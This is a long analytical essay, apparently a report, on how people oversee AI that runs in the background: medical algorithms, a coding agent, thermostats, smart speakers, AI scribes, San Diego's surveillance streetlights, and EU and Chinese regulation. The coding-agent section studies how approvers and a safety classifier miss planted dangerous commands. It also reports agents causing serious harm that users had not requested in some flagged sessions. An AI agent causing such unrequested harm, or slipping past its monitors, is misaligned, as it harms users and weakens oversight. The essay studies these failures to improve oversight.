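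The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how much care they needed. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care, so the algorithm gave them lower scores. It predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so testing its accuracy on costs would not have revealed the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the bias would have raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

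Doctors could use their own judgement about whom to enrol, but they corrected only a small part of the bias. Each doctor saw individual patients, and a low score for any one of them could easily look reasonable. The pattern became clear only when researchers compared the scores and health records of nearly 50,000 people. Doctors missed it because they lacked that information, and a more noticeable algorithm, perhaps with a name and a friendly voice, would not have provided it.

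The audit used data from 2013 to 2015 and appeared in October 2019, up to six years after the algorithm had scored the patients. The algorithm's developer then found the same bias in a national dataset of 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, the developer tried a version that predicted health as well as costs, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. The test used existing records, so it doesn't show how patients fared in hospitals afterwards.

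The Epic sepsis model was easier to notice because it could send alerts. Epic sells electronic health record software, and hundreds of US hospitals had adopted its model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) evaluated the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

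The researchers found that the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't in 63% of comparisons. Guessing would achieve 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%. About 66 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged about 181 of every 1,000 stays, but only 22 of those involved sepsis, and it missed the other 44 cases.

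As with the fall detector, doctors who respond to the model's alerts can see its false alarms but not the cases it misses. They will find about one case of sepsis for every eight alerts, and may start to ignore the alerts. Someone with access to all the records had to count the missed cases.

The evaluation covered hospital stays starting in December 2018, two and a half years before its results appeared. Epic objected that the researchers hadn't first tuned the model to the hospital, as Epic recommends. In 2022 Epic released a revised version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. Training on local data may improve the predictions, but it also makes one hospital's evaluation weaker evidence about the version another hospital uses.

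Later research on the original model had mixed results. A 2024 study, also from the University of Michigan, counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a common test when they suspect serious infection. The model scored 53% on the same measure, barely better than guessing. It seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors were already worried, so an alert could look like independent support for their suspicion when it was partly based on that suspicion.

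However, in a randomised trial with about 600 emergency patients at MetroHealth hospital in Cleveland, patients received antibiotics sooner when the model's alerts went to doctors and pharmacists, after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0. A model with many false alarms can therefore still be useful if staff have the time and a clear duty to respond.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks in several steps, using tools to edit files, run commands or send messages. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, takes instructions in conversation but can then work unattended. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before stopping. The longest runs, about one in 1,000, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. During runs that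 long, the agent is more like background software than a chat partner.

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users by default to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

An experiment gave better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which an AI classifier blocks actions that it judges too risky. The published totals imply this breakdown:

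| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands. Testers rejected only six of the 116 commands it allowed (about 5%), compared with 15% of those it blocked. People therefore tended to miss the same commands as the classifier, which makes them a weak backup for it.

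Anthropic was defending a change to its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files were at risk, but they knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. The gap is so large that auto mode seems likely to have some advantage in ordinary use, though the exact figures may differ.

These failures occurred even though the dangerous command was on the screen and the agent could not continue until the tester responded. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Repetition seems the most likely explanation for the decline, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem "approval fatigue". Even the early rate was low, perhaps because some testers did not understand the commands or assumed that a test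 environment was safe.

Users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its individual requests. They can dislike a plan without finding an error in it, so the difference doesn't show that they catch more mistakes when they review plans. But reviewing plans does give them fewer, more meaningful decisions to make.

### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users may have found a better way to supervise. In Anthropic's usage data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also increased with experience, from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic concludes that experienced users approve fewer steps but watch the work and intervene when they need to.

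By contrast, The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the figures, because interruptions nearly doubled but remained uncommon.

Many interruptions also had nothing to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, users already had enough help to continue alone. If new and experienced users interrupted for the same reasons in the same proportions, interruptions to add context or corrections rose from about 1.6% of turns for new users to 2.9% for experienced ones. Some of that increase may come from harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. The rise in automatic approval may also partly reflect people changing a default setting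 that they never liked.

Mitchell and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing in their August 2026 paper that supervising agents wears down the abilities it requires. A user has to pursue her own goal while judging actions that the agent produces faster than she can read them. As she does less of the work herself, she may lose the skill to recognise a bad step. They cite research in which experienced developers took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

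The position paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, a tired user who accepts a confident summary helps train the agent to produce more confident summaries, which would make errors harder for future users to spot. This loop is a prediction, and the paper reports no new experiment.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that they have to authorise. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents are changing. But Anthropic's usage data suggest that people are already adapting to some extent. The experiment with dangerous commands isn't evidence against this, because the testers were approving individual steps, a habit that experienced users seem to be giving up.

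Neither dataset shows whether people who watch and interrupt catch more errors. Among Anthropic staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Staff may have intervened less because the agent made fewer mistakes or because they had stopped looking for them, and the success rate could have risen in either case.

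Data from real sessions have a similar weakness. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions from people who had agreed to share their data.

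Even if programmers supervise agents well by interrupting them, office workers may find it harder. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, but someone whose agent has drafted a contract or sorted a month of invoices may need to redo much of the work to check it. Software engineering made up nearly half of the agent actions Anthropic saw from customers who build on its models, while business uses such as sales and finance each accounted for a few percent. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps, which may lead many people who don't write code to supervise agents by interrupting them.

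Auto mode moves much of the checking to a classifier that also runs in the background. The classifier blocked dangerous commands at the same rate however long a session lasted. But it allowed 11% of the planted commands, and a user who sees no warning can't tell whether an action was safe or the classifier missed a dangerous one. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

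Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors to check whether overseers are still paying attention. They warn that employers could misuse the results to judge workers, and that people may learn to spot the planted errors without becoming more careful in general. The method could still test Anthropic's claim about experienced users. Researchers could plant the same harmful step midway through a long job, with one group approving every action and another free to watch and interrupt. They could then count how many people in each group stopped the step before it did damage.

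## Smart homes, hospital rooms and city streets

Pilots and programmers supervise software as part of their jobs, but nobody has the job of supervising a home thermostat, and people walking under a streetlight usually can't tell what its camera records. Ambient AI has run in homes, clinics and streets for years, long enough to show who keeps monitoring it after the novelty wears off.

### A thermostat that learns

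The Nest thermostat went on sale in October 2011 and was the first mass-market thermostat in the US to use machine learning. For about a week it recorded when people turned the temperature up or down. It then built a schedule from those changes and kept revising it. If its motion sensor detected nobody for about two hours, a feature called Auto-Away switched the house to an energy-saving temperature.

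For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people from 19 US households in 2012. Ten of the households also kept a diary for three weeks. At first, the Nest thermostat made people pay more attention to their heating and cooling than their old thermostats had. They liked the phone app, and some studied its record of when the system had run. One man saw that his air conditioner was running for ten or more hours a day. He set it one degree warmer, which cut the running time to six or seven hours.

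This interest faded once most participants had settled on a schedule, and they looked less at both the schedule and the record. Yang, Newman and Forlizzi (2014), in *Making Sustainability Sustainable*, compared the Nest with conventional thermostats and likewise found that the Nest changed people's habits only for a while.

People were much more likely to notice a mistake if they were at home to feel it. One man working at home noticed the room growing uncomfortably warm. He found that it was about 80°F because Auto-Away had switched on as if the house were empty, and he corrected it immediately. In four of the ten diary households, Auto-Away failed to switch on when the house was empty, so the system kept heating or cooling it with nobody there to notice. In one of these households, Auto-Away had been failing for several days, during the hottest week, before anyone realised. These two kinds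 of failure resemble the fall detector's false alarms and missed falls, respectively.

People could usually recognise a poor schedule when they looked at one. Nine participants said the Nest remembered their settings well enough, while eight said the learning worked badly. Several found that it had simply copied every adjustment they made, so they edited the schedule by hand.

Correcting the thermostat was harder because participants didn't know how it learned. The man in the warm room turned Auto-Away off, then walked past the sensor every hour for six hours in case it was still on. A week later he found that the air conditioner had been cooling his empty house all day. Another man deleted some temporary changes from his schedule and found that the Nest had stopped learning, which he thought was probably his fault.

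These participants were probably more watchful than most owners. Of the 19 people mainly in charge of a Nest, 18 were men, and the group tended to be technically skilled and keen on new gadgets. Yang and Newman also relied on what people noticed and reported, so they couldn't count the mistakes that everyone missed. But neglecting a thermostat may be sensible, since an undetected fault wastes only some money and makes the home a little less comfortable.

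### Energy agents and overrides

Some thermostats also change people's settings deliberately, to save energy. Nest Labs' *Seasonal Savings* (2013) describes a feature that adjusts a schedule over several weeks until it uses 5–10% less heating and cooling on average. Users can change the temperature back at any time. In its regulatory filing *Advice No. 5028-A*, the Californian gas company SoCalGas cites Nest's own results from Massachusetts in the winter of 2015. There, 54% of eligible thermostats completed the adjustments, and participants' temperature settings fell by an average of 1.3°F over three weeks.

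That is about 0.06°F a day, which hardly anyone would feel. A household that completed all three weeks may have approved of the changes or never noticed them. The remaining 46% isn't an override rate, because thermostats could also drop out for other reasons.

People do step in when they are uncomfortable. In two field experiments in California, researchers randomly gave free smart thermostats to some of 1,385 volunteer households. Over 18 months the thermostats made little difference to energy use, and usage records suggest that users' own changes cancelled much of the expected saving. These people were controlling the system, but it's a stretch to call this error correction, because many may just have preferred a warmer house to a smaller bill.

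Manual control is also not especially accurate. Koehler, Ziebart and colleagues (2013) gave ten people remote control of their heating and feedback on their energy use for three months. By the researchers' measure, participants controlled their heating with 78.8% accuracy, a 6.3% improvement on not having the system. In a later British trial, 30 households lived for a month with heating that responded to changing electricity prices, and they formed different ideas of how it worked.

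An energy company can also take the override away. In August 2022, about 22,000 Xcel Energy customers in Colorado couldn't turn down their smart thermostats during a heatwave, the television station Denver7 reported. They had joined a scheme that paid them to let the company adjust their air conditioning. Normally they could opt out of an adjustment, but this time Xcel had declared an energy emergency. Everyone affected could feel the problem and had a thermostat on the wall, but they had no usable control.

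### Smart speakers and the people who didn't buy them

A smart speaker such as an Amazon Echo is conversational AI when someone talks to it. The rest of the time, its microphone stays on to detect the wake word. Owners can play back saved recordings to check what it picked up, and they can delete them.

In *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (2019), Nathan Malkin and colleagues surveyed 116 owners of Amazon and Google speakers. Almost half didn't know that the companies kept their recordings permanently and that they could review them. Only a quarter had reviewed any, and very few had deleted any. So even among owners who knew they could oversee their speaker by reviewing its recordings, only about half had done so.

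For *Alexa, Are You Listening?* (2018), Josephine Lau, Benjamin Zimmerman and Florian Schaub interviewed 17 users and 17 non-users of smart speakers, and the users also kept diaries. Users rarely used the privacy controls, which didn't fit their needs well. Muting the microphone, for example, also stops the speaker from responding to the voice commands people bought it for. The controls have changed since the study. In March 2025 Amazon withdrew a setting that had let owners of some Echo models keep their voice recordings off its servers.

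Guests have fewer options than owners. The person who sets up a smart speaker usually links it to an account on their phone, and that account holds the recordings and most of the settings. A guest can press the mute button or ask the host to unplug the speaker, but can't look up what it recorded and may not notice an indicator light.

People who live in the house can be in much the same position. Christine Geeng and Franziska Roesner (2019), in *Who's In Control?*, studied 18 people in shared smart homes and found that whoever installed the devices had an outsized role in choosing, controlling and fixing them. Yang and Newman also found one main user in each household. One owner set his schedule by hand so that the Nest wouldn't learn from the rest of his family, because he thought they often set the temperature needlessly high or low. When another owner's pregnant daughter came to stay,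 they turned the temperature down for her, and the Nest treated this as a new daily habit that only the owner could undo.

The owner may act on other people's behalf. Malkin and colleagues found that owners were more protective of recordings of children and guests than of recordings of themselves. But this protection depends on the owner's goodwill, and on whether the owner checks at all. A care home resident with a sensor above her bed depends on the owner in the same way a guest does, even though she lives there.

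### A draft note for the doctor to sign

An ambient AI scribe writes up a medical consultation. An app records the doctor and patient talking, and speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript. A language model picks out what seems medically relevant and arranges it under headings such as history, examination and plan. This draft becomes the official note only after the doctor reads, edits and signs it.

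Errors can enter at any of these steps. Aaron Tierney and colleagues (2024) described one from the introduction of scribes at the Permanente Medical Group in California. A doctor had talked about scheduling a prostate examination, and the draft recorded that the examination had taken place.

Elham Asgari and colleagues (2025) measured how often such errors happen in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*. Clinicians compared 450 notes written by a language model with the transcripts they were based on. They counted an error as major if it could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

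| Type of error | Sentences checked | Sentences with an error | Major errors | Major errors per 100 notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented content | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.5%) | 84 | 19 |
| Omitted content | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.5%) | 286 | 64 |

Even error rates of 1.5% and 3.5% add up, because a note has about 29 sentences and a consultation over 100. The team included staff from Tortus, which develops a scribe. The figures combine many versions of the instructions given to the model, so a finished product might do better.

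Omissions are the greater worry for oversight. A doctor who reads that she examined a patient's prostate knows whether she did, but to catch an omission she has to remember something that isn't on the page, possibly after seeing several more patients.

The first randomised trials of scribes mostly measured time and burnout. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-month trial, begun in November 2024, that assigned 238 outpatient doctors from 14 specialties to one of two scribes or to their usual way of writing notes. According to the trade magazine 24x7, doctors using the Nabla scribe cut their average time per note by 41 seconds, to 3 minutes 49 seconds. The comparison group's time also fell, by 18 seconds, so Nabla saved about 23 seconds per note. The other scribe, Microsoft's DAX, made no clear difference. Doctors reported that the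 drafts occasionally contained clinically significant inaccuracies, and there was one mild safety event.

The average saving of 23 seconds is hard to interpret. It could be small because doctors check the drafts carefully, since signing every draft unread would save far more time. It could also be small because the average includes visits in which doctors didn't use the scribe. The reports of inaccuracies include only errors that somebody noticed.

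UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* describes a second trial, in which Majid Afshar and colleagues introduced a scribe to 66 doctors and other practitioners in three waves of 22. The practitioners' exhaustion fell, and Consultant360, a website for clinicians, reports that the researchers observed no drift in the software's performance. But doctors can gradually stop reading a scribe's notes closely even if it keeps making the same number of mistakes.

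Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* used observational data to compare more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes with 6,770 who didn't. The 32% of users who turned to a scribe in more than half of their visits had three times the reduction in documentation time. They may have edited the scribe's notes less, but they may also have grown quicker at editing or had patients whose visits suited a scribe.

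The best evidence I would want here comes from a neighbouring task.

In a study by Joshua Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care doctors answered simulated patient messages with the help of AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. On average the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors, and they sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited. Doctors reviewing a scribe's note should do better, since they took part in the conversation. If they did no better, about 55 of the 83 major errors per 100 notes in the table would end up in patients' records.

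A hospital could measure how much doctors edit AI notes by comparing each draft with the signed note, but a fall in edits over several months would be as ambiguous as the fall in interventions by Anthropic's staff. Comparing a sample of signed notes with the recordings would show whether the drafts had improved or the doctors had stopped checking them. MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the 'modest savings' chapter* reports on a study in which humans wrote better notes than AI scribes did. The study's researchers want hospitals to treat AI notes as drafts and call for evaluations that don't depend on the vendors.

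### San Diego's streetlights

On December 13, 2016, San Diego's city council unanimously approved a contract to fit about 8,600 streetlights with efficient LED lamps. About 4,200 of them would also get sensor nodes. The city's environmental department presented the project as a way to cut energy costs, and General Electric offered a $30 million loan that the city could repay from the savings.

Each node had cameras and microphones. Its software turned their input into anonymous code that recorded, for example, a passing vehicle's size, direction and speed. Planners could use the code to study traffic and parking. The node also kept the original video for five days before overwriting it.

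The council's papers did mention this. *Report on Intelligent Cities Street Lights* (2020), from the San Diego City Attorney's Office, notes that the ordinance listed public safety among the uses and that the contract offered access to "photos and video". Voice of San Diego, a local news site, found the word "Surveillance" on only one page of the packet. But the hearings lasted only a few minutes, and council members mostly asked about maintenance and the loan's interest rate. Four council offices told La Prensa San Diego that staff briefings before the vote hadn't covered the cameras. One councilman remembered hearing about surveillance and being assured that police couldn't get the raw video.

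The police themselves took more than a year to realise that the streetlights contained cameras. They made their first request in August 2018, for footage of a killing downtown, and by January 2020 they had requested footage in more than 200 investigations. They said it had helped solve more than 100 crimes. The department did not publish its own rules for using the video until March 2019. Two councilmen who had voted for the streetlights learned of the police access only when Voice of San Diego contacted them.

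In this case, the system's hidden form damaged oversight. People could have seen a camera by looking up, but neither the public nor most of the council knew to look for one. Rushed hearings made the problem worse, and a councilman blamed city hall's habit of presenting major proposals at the last minute.

After protests, the mayor ordered the cameras off in 2020. That November the council took its first vote for an ordinance on surveillance technology (Wray, 2020, *San Diego City Council backs surveillance technology ordinances*), and it adopted the law in 2022. City staff now have to hold community meetings and submit an impact report and a use policy for each technology. According to Cities Today, a volunteer Privacy Advisory Board reviews these, the council votes, and approved technologies come back for review every year.

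StateScoop reported in 2023 that the city had more than 300 technologies to review. The council moved the deadline for existing ones from September 2023 to September 2026.

### Why the cameras came back, and went again

In August 2023 San Diego's council approved cameras on 500 streetlights, this time openly for police use. Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (2023) called it the first major approval under the new ordinance. Flock Safety supplied automated licence plate readers, which record passing vehicles in a searchable database.

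By 2025 the system was publicly known. That November the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board found both Flock and the police in breach of the ordinance, and advised the council to stop using the plate readers until the police had revised their annual report (*PAB Review and Recommendation*, 2025). Hundreds of people spoke at the council's December meeting, most of them against the readers. The council voted five to three to keep them, KPBS (2025) reported, and renewed all 54 of the police technologies under review. Like Ofqual's advisory group, the board could identify and report the problem but couldn't make anyone act on it.

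Eleven months later, the council reversed itself. *San Diego shuts off all ALPR, Smart Streetlight cameras* (Balc, 2026) reports that on November 16, 2026, the council voted 7–0 to end the use of the plate readers and 5–2 to withdraw approval for the streetlight cameras, which the city couldn't separate from the readers in a contract worth nearly $12 million.

News of how the police had used the readers helped change the council's vote. Internal investigators had used them to track an officer and a domestic violence victim with whom he was allegedly having an inappropriate relationship. NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) reports that the police said their policy allowed such searches and that they had made them in only six misconduct investigations. Two council members who had backed the readers in 2025 withdrew their support after the news, and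 a third had already done so in October.

The ordinance deserves some credit, because its annual review gave the council a regular occasion to stop the programme. But the city had switched off the first cameras without the ordinance. Political pressure had also grown. *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted by PANA, which campaigned against the cameras, reports that residents were worried about the Trump administration's immigration crackdown and that campaigns against Flock were under way across the country.

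Police officers lost access to the system the day after the vote, except for two administrators who are shutting it down. The city will remove the cameras by February 1, according to *San Diego begins process to remove Flock license plate cameras* (Ludy, 2026). The council kept dozens of other police surveillance technologies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had revealed in April that the police had signed a contract for another Flock product, a platform called Nova, without taking it through the review. The police say Nova was exempt.

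### With and without a signature

These systems all work in the background, but people oversee them in very different ways. One large difference is whether any of a system's actions need a person's approval first.

| System | Who can check it | When they check | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning thermostat | The owner | When they feel uncomfortable or open the app | Heating or cooling an empty house |
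| Smart speaker | The account holder | If they open the app | Recordings nobody meant to make |
| Ambient scribe | The doctor | Before signing each note | Omissions |
| Plate readers in San Diego | Police managers, the privacy board and the council | During investigations and at the annual review | Improper searches that nobody reports |

A doctor must sign off on a scribe's draft, knows that AI wrote it, and can change it. The thermostat acts without prior approval, and its owner may find out later or never. Requiring a signature therefore secures awareness and the ability to act, the first and last links of the chain. It does much less for the two middle links, as the doctors who sent faulty drafts unchanged showed.

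For systems that make many small decisions, reviewing samples and logs and giving people an easy way to undo mistakes makes more sense than requiring human approval every time. Most people don't want to approve each half-degree change in temperature, and a police officer can't sign off on every passing car.

None of these deployments had a visible counterpart, such as a robot doing the same job, so they can't show how much the hidden form itself weakened oversight. The thermostat diaries recorded only the faults that somebody noticed, and the time doctors saved on notes doesn't show how many errors were in the notes they signed. The San Diego dispute was about who searched the data and why, so it doesn't show how often the cameras misread a plate, or whether an officer who got a false match would have realised before stopping the car.

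## Laws, registers and audits for systems no one watches in person

Few drivers can tell when the software in their brakes is working, let alone whether it is working well. They mostly stay safe anyway because engineers, regulators and accident investigators check it for them. This seriously challenges the claim that invisible systems escape oversight. If institutions check a system well enough, it may not matter that its users never think about it.

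### How brakes and aircraft get checked

Electronic stability control compares where a driver is steering with how the car is turning. If the car starts to skid, the system brakes individual wheels within a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone to approve the action. The US has required it on all new cars and light trucks since September 2011. Each car model has to stay stable in a test with sharp steering at 50 miles an hour and have a warning light that comes on if the system develops a fault. The driver only has to notice the light and take the car to a garage.

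Aircraft certification sets stricter limits on failures that would do more harm. Under US and European rules, a failure that could destroy an airliner must have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less, and no single fault may cause it. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, too long to confirm this with test flights, so engineers calculate the probability from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance of both failing in the same hour is one in 10 billion, well within the limit. But if one failure in 100 has a cause that disables both computers, such as a shared software bug, the chance rises to about one in 10 million, 100 times the limit. Certification therefore depends on assumptions such as independence, and MCAS was certified on wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond.

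Checks on aircraft continue after approval. Recorders store flight data, and a confidential reporting system that NASA has run since 1976 lets pilots and controllers describe near misses with less fear of punishment. If a pattern of problems emerges, regulators can order every operator of an aircraft model to inspect or modify it.

Institutions can also pool evidence that no single user has. If a fall detector catches 300 falls in a row, its supplier can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 100 (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05). A care home with 50 falls a year would need six years to collect that evidence. A supplier with 100 such homes could collect it in about three weeks, but only if the homes report the falls the detector missed.

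Drivers can help reveal a software fault just by describing what they feel. In February 2010, Toyota recalled about 437,000 hybrid cars worldwide after drivers reported that the brakes seemed to let go briefly on rough or slippery roads. The cause was the antilock software, which dealers updated.

The same arrangements can fail for years. In 2014 General Motors recalled about 2.6 million cars because the ignition switch could slip out of position and cut power to the airbags. Some of its engineers had known about the switch for around a decade, and the US road safety regulator had considered investigating the airbag failures in 2007 but decided against it. A compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

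Institutions can replace moment-to-moment watching only if failures leave evidence that reaches someone whose job is to look for patterns and who has the power to force a repair. The system in use must also be the version that somebody tested, which is harder to guarantee when a supplier updates a model every month or a hospital retrains it on its own patients. Car brakes meet these conditions better than most AI does. If a biased score keeps a patient out of a care programme, there may be no sign that anything went wrong, whereas a crash leaves a wreck to investigate.

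### The EU's duties for overseers

The EU's AI Act relies on both institutions and individual overseers. It gives duties to providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and to deployers, the organisations that use it. Under *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, "remain aware" of automation bias, override the system and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

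*Article 26*, on the European Commission's website, requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, report serious incidents and suspend use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. These duties apply whether or not the system has a body or a voice.

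*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The complacency experiments support this, because people missed failures when they had other tasks to do. A provider can warn a care home's night staff about automation bias but can't control how many tasks the home gives them. The deployer's duty to support its overseers could fill some of this gap if regulators read it as covering workload.

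These duties are also not in force yet. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

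Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The exemption could favour embedded AI, since a building's owner may leave a working sensor system unchanged for a decade.

Cars, aircraft and, since the 2026 amendments, machinery are regulated mostly under their own safety laws rather than the EU's AI Act. The European Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028, while aviation rules need only take the Act's requirements "into account". Machinery inspectors will therefore be the main overseers of industrial robots, which are among the most visible AI systems.

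### AI that never speaks to anyone

The disclosure duty in Article 50 of the EU AI Act depends on a system's form. Since August 2, 2026, providers have had to make sure that people know when they are interacting with AI, unless it is obvious. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty applies only if the system is designed for a genuine two-way exchange and communicates with the person directly. It doesn't cover AI that works only in the background. Breaches can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

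Article 50 would require the care home's bedside assistant to make clear that it is AI, but not the ceiling sensors. A robot isn't covered just because it has a body. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* gives the example of assembly robots that interact with one another in a closed factory, which fall outside the duty unless the chain ends in an interaction with a person. The article therefore requires a notice mainly where a conversation could already make people suspect they are dealing with AI.

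Some silent systems are an exception. According to the European Commission's *Article 50* page, deployers must inform anyone exposed to AI that recognises emotions or sorts people into categories by their biometric data, unless the law permits its use against crime. If the ceiling sensors also read residents' faces for signs of distress, the home would have to tell the residents.

Other duties depend on what a system does. This table compares three invented examples, assuming that the chatbot is not high-risk and the other two are:

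| Duty | Shop's chatbot | Software that screens job applicants | Safety software in a power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are interacting with AI | Yes, unless obvious | Only if it talks to them | No |
| Assign competent overseers and keep logs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tell people it helps to make decisions about them | No | Yes | Rarely relevant |
| Register the system | No | In the EU database | In a national register |
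| Explain significant decisions on request | No | Yes | No |
| Main duties apply from | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | December 2, 2027 |

AI used in infrastructure is subject to the Act's safety duties if it is high-risk, even if it never communicates with anyone. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. But the 2026 amendments exclude AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that only shortens queues at traffic lights might therefore be excluded, depending on whether its failure would be dangerous.

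The public gets few rights over infrastructure AI, even when it is high-risk. *Article 49* (European Commission) requires these systems to be registered nationally instead of in the EU database. *Article 27* (European Commission) exempts deployers from assessing the systems' effects on fundamental rights, and *Article 86* (European Commission) gives people no right to an explanation of decisions based on them. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people can't challenge an unfair or mistaken decision made by an obscure algorithm.

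That objection is strongest for decisions about individuals, such as cutting off one household's heating. When a whole grid fails, everyone notices, and an explanation to each customer would do little to prevent another failure. The Act gives providers two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, instead of the usual 15. This approach makes sense if regulators investigate those reports well, since hardly anyone else will be able to.

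### China's rules for human-like AI

China has separate rules for AI that acts like a person, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other departments and in effect since July 15, 2026. Jiang (2026) reports in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* that the rules cover public services that simulate human personality traits and offer sustained emotional interaction. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, they exclude services such as customer-service bots. Providers must assess a service's safety before launching it, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

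The Chinese rules address a different danger than Article 14 does. Singer and Sheehan (2026) describe the December 2025 draft as targeting addiction and other psychological harms from companions and chatbots. Even a companion that made no factual errors could cause those harms, so the Chinese rules aren't just a stricter version of the EU's duty to disclose AI.

China also has new standards for humanoid robots and draft rules on virtual humans. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) connect both to the measures in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a law firm's commentary. They see the result as a layered system that covers conversational AI, on-screen characters and physical machines.

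Embedded AI comes under older rules. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026) explains that China's 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms covers software that ranks content, filters searches or dispatches work. Providers whose algorithms can shape public opinion or mobilise people must file them with the authorities and assess their safety. Users must be able to turn off personalised recommendations and must be told the basic logic behind them. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar opt-out for very large platforms.

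An off switch in the settings lets people turn a filter off, and it is also a way for them to find out that the filter exists. A switch might have alerted some of the Facebook users in the 2015 study. But smart speaker owners rarely used their privacy controls, so many people may never open the menu. The 2022 regulation also concerns online information services, not systems such as grid controllers or fall detectors, which have no feed to personalise.

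Drawing boundaries by human likeness is also difficult. The legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the July measures for imprecise definitions and for not making clear whom they regulate. They propose a general definition with a list of examples, and separate duties for direct and indirect providers. A company that supplies a language model to someone else's companion app would then know which rules to follow.

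### Registers with missing entries

Public registers could help outsiders find systems they can't see. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened two of the first algorithm registers in September 2020, each with only a few entries. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen warned in *Dutch Comfort* (2021) that such registers can encourage "ethics theater", making AI seem a normal part of city government while leaving out the question of whether the city should use it.

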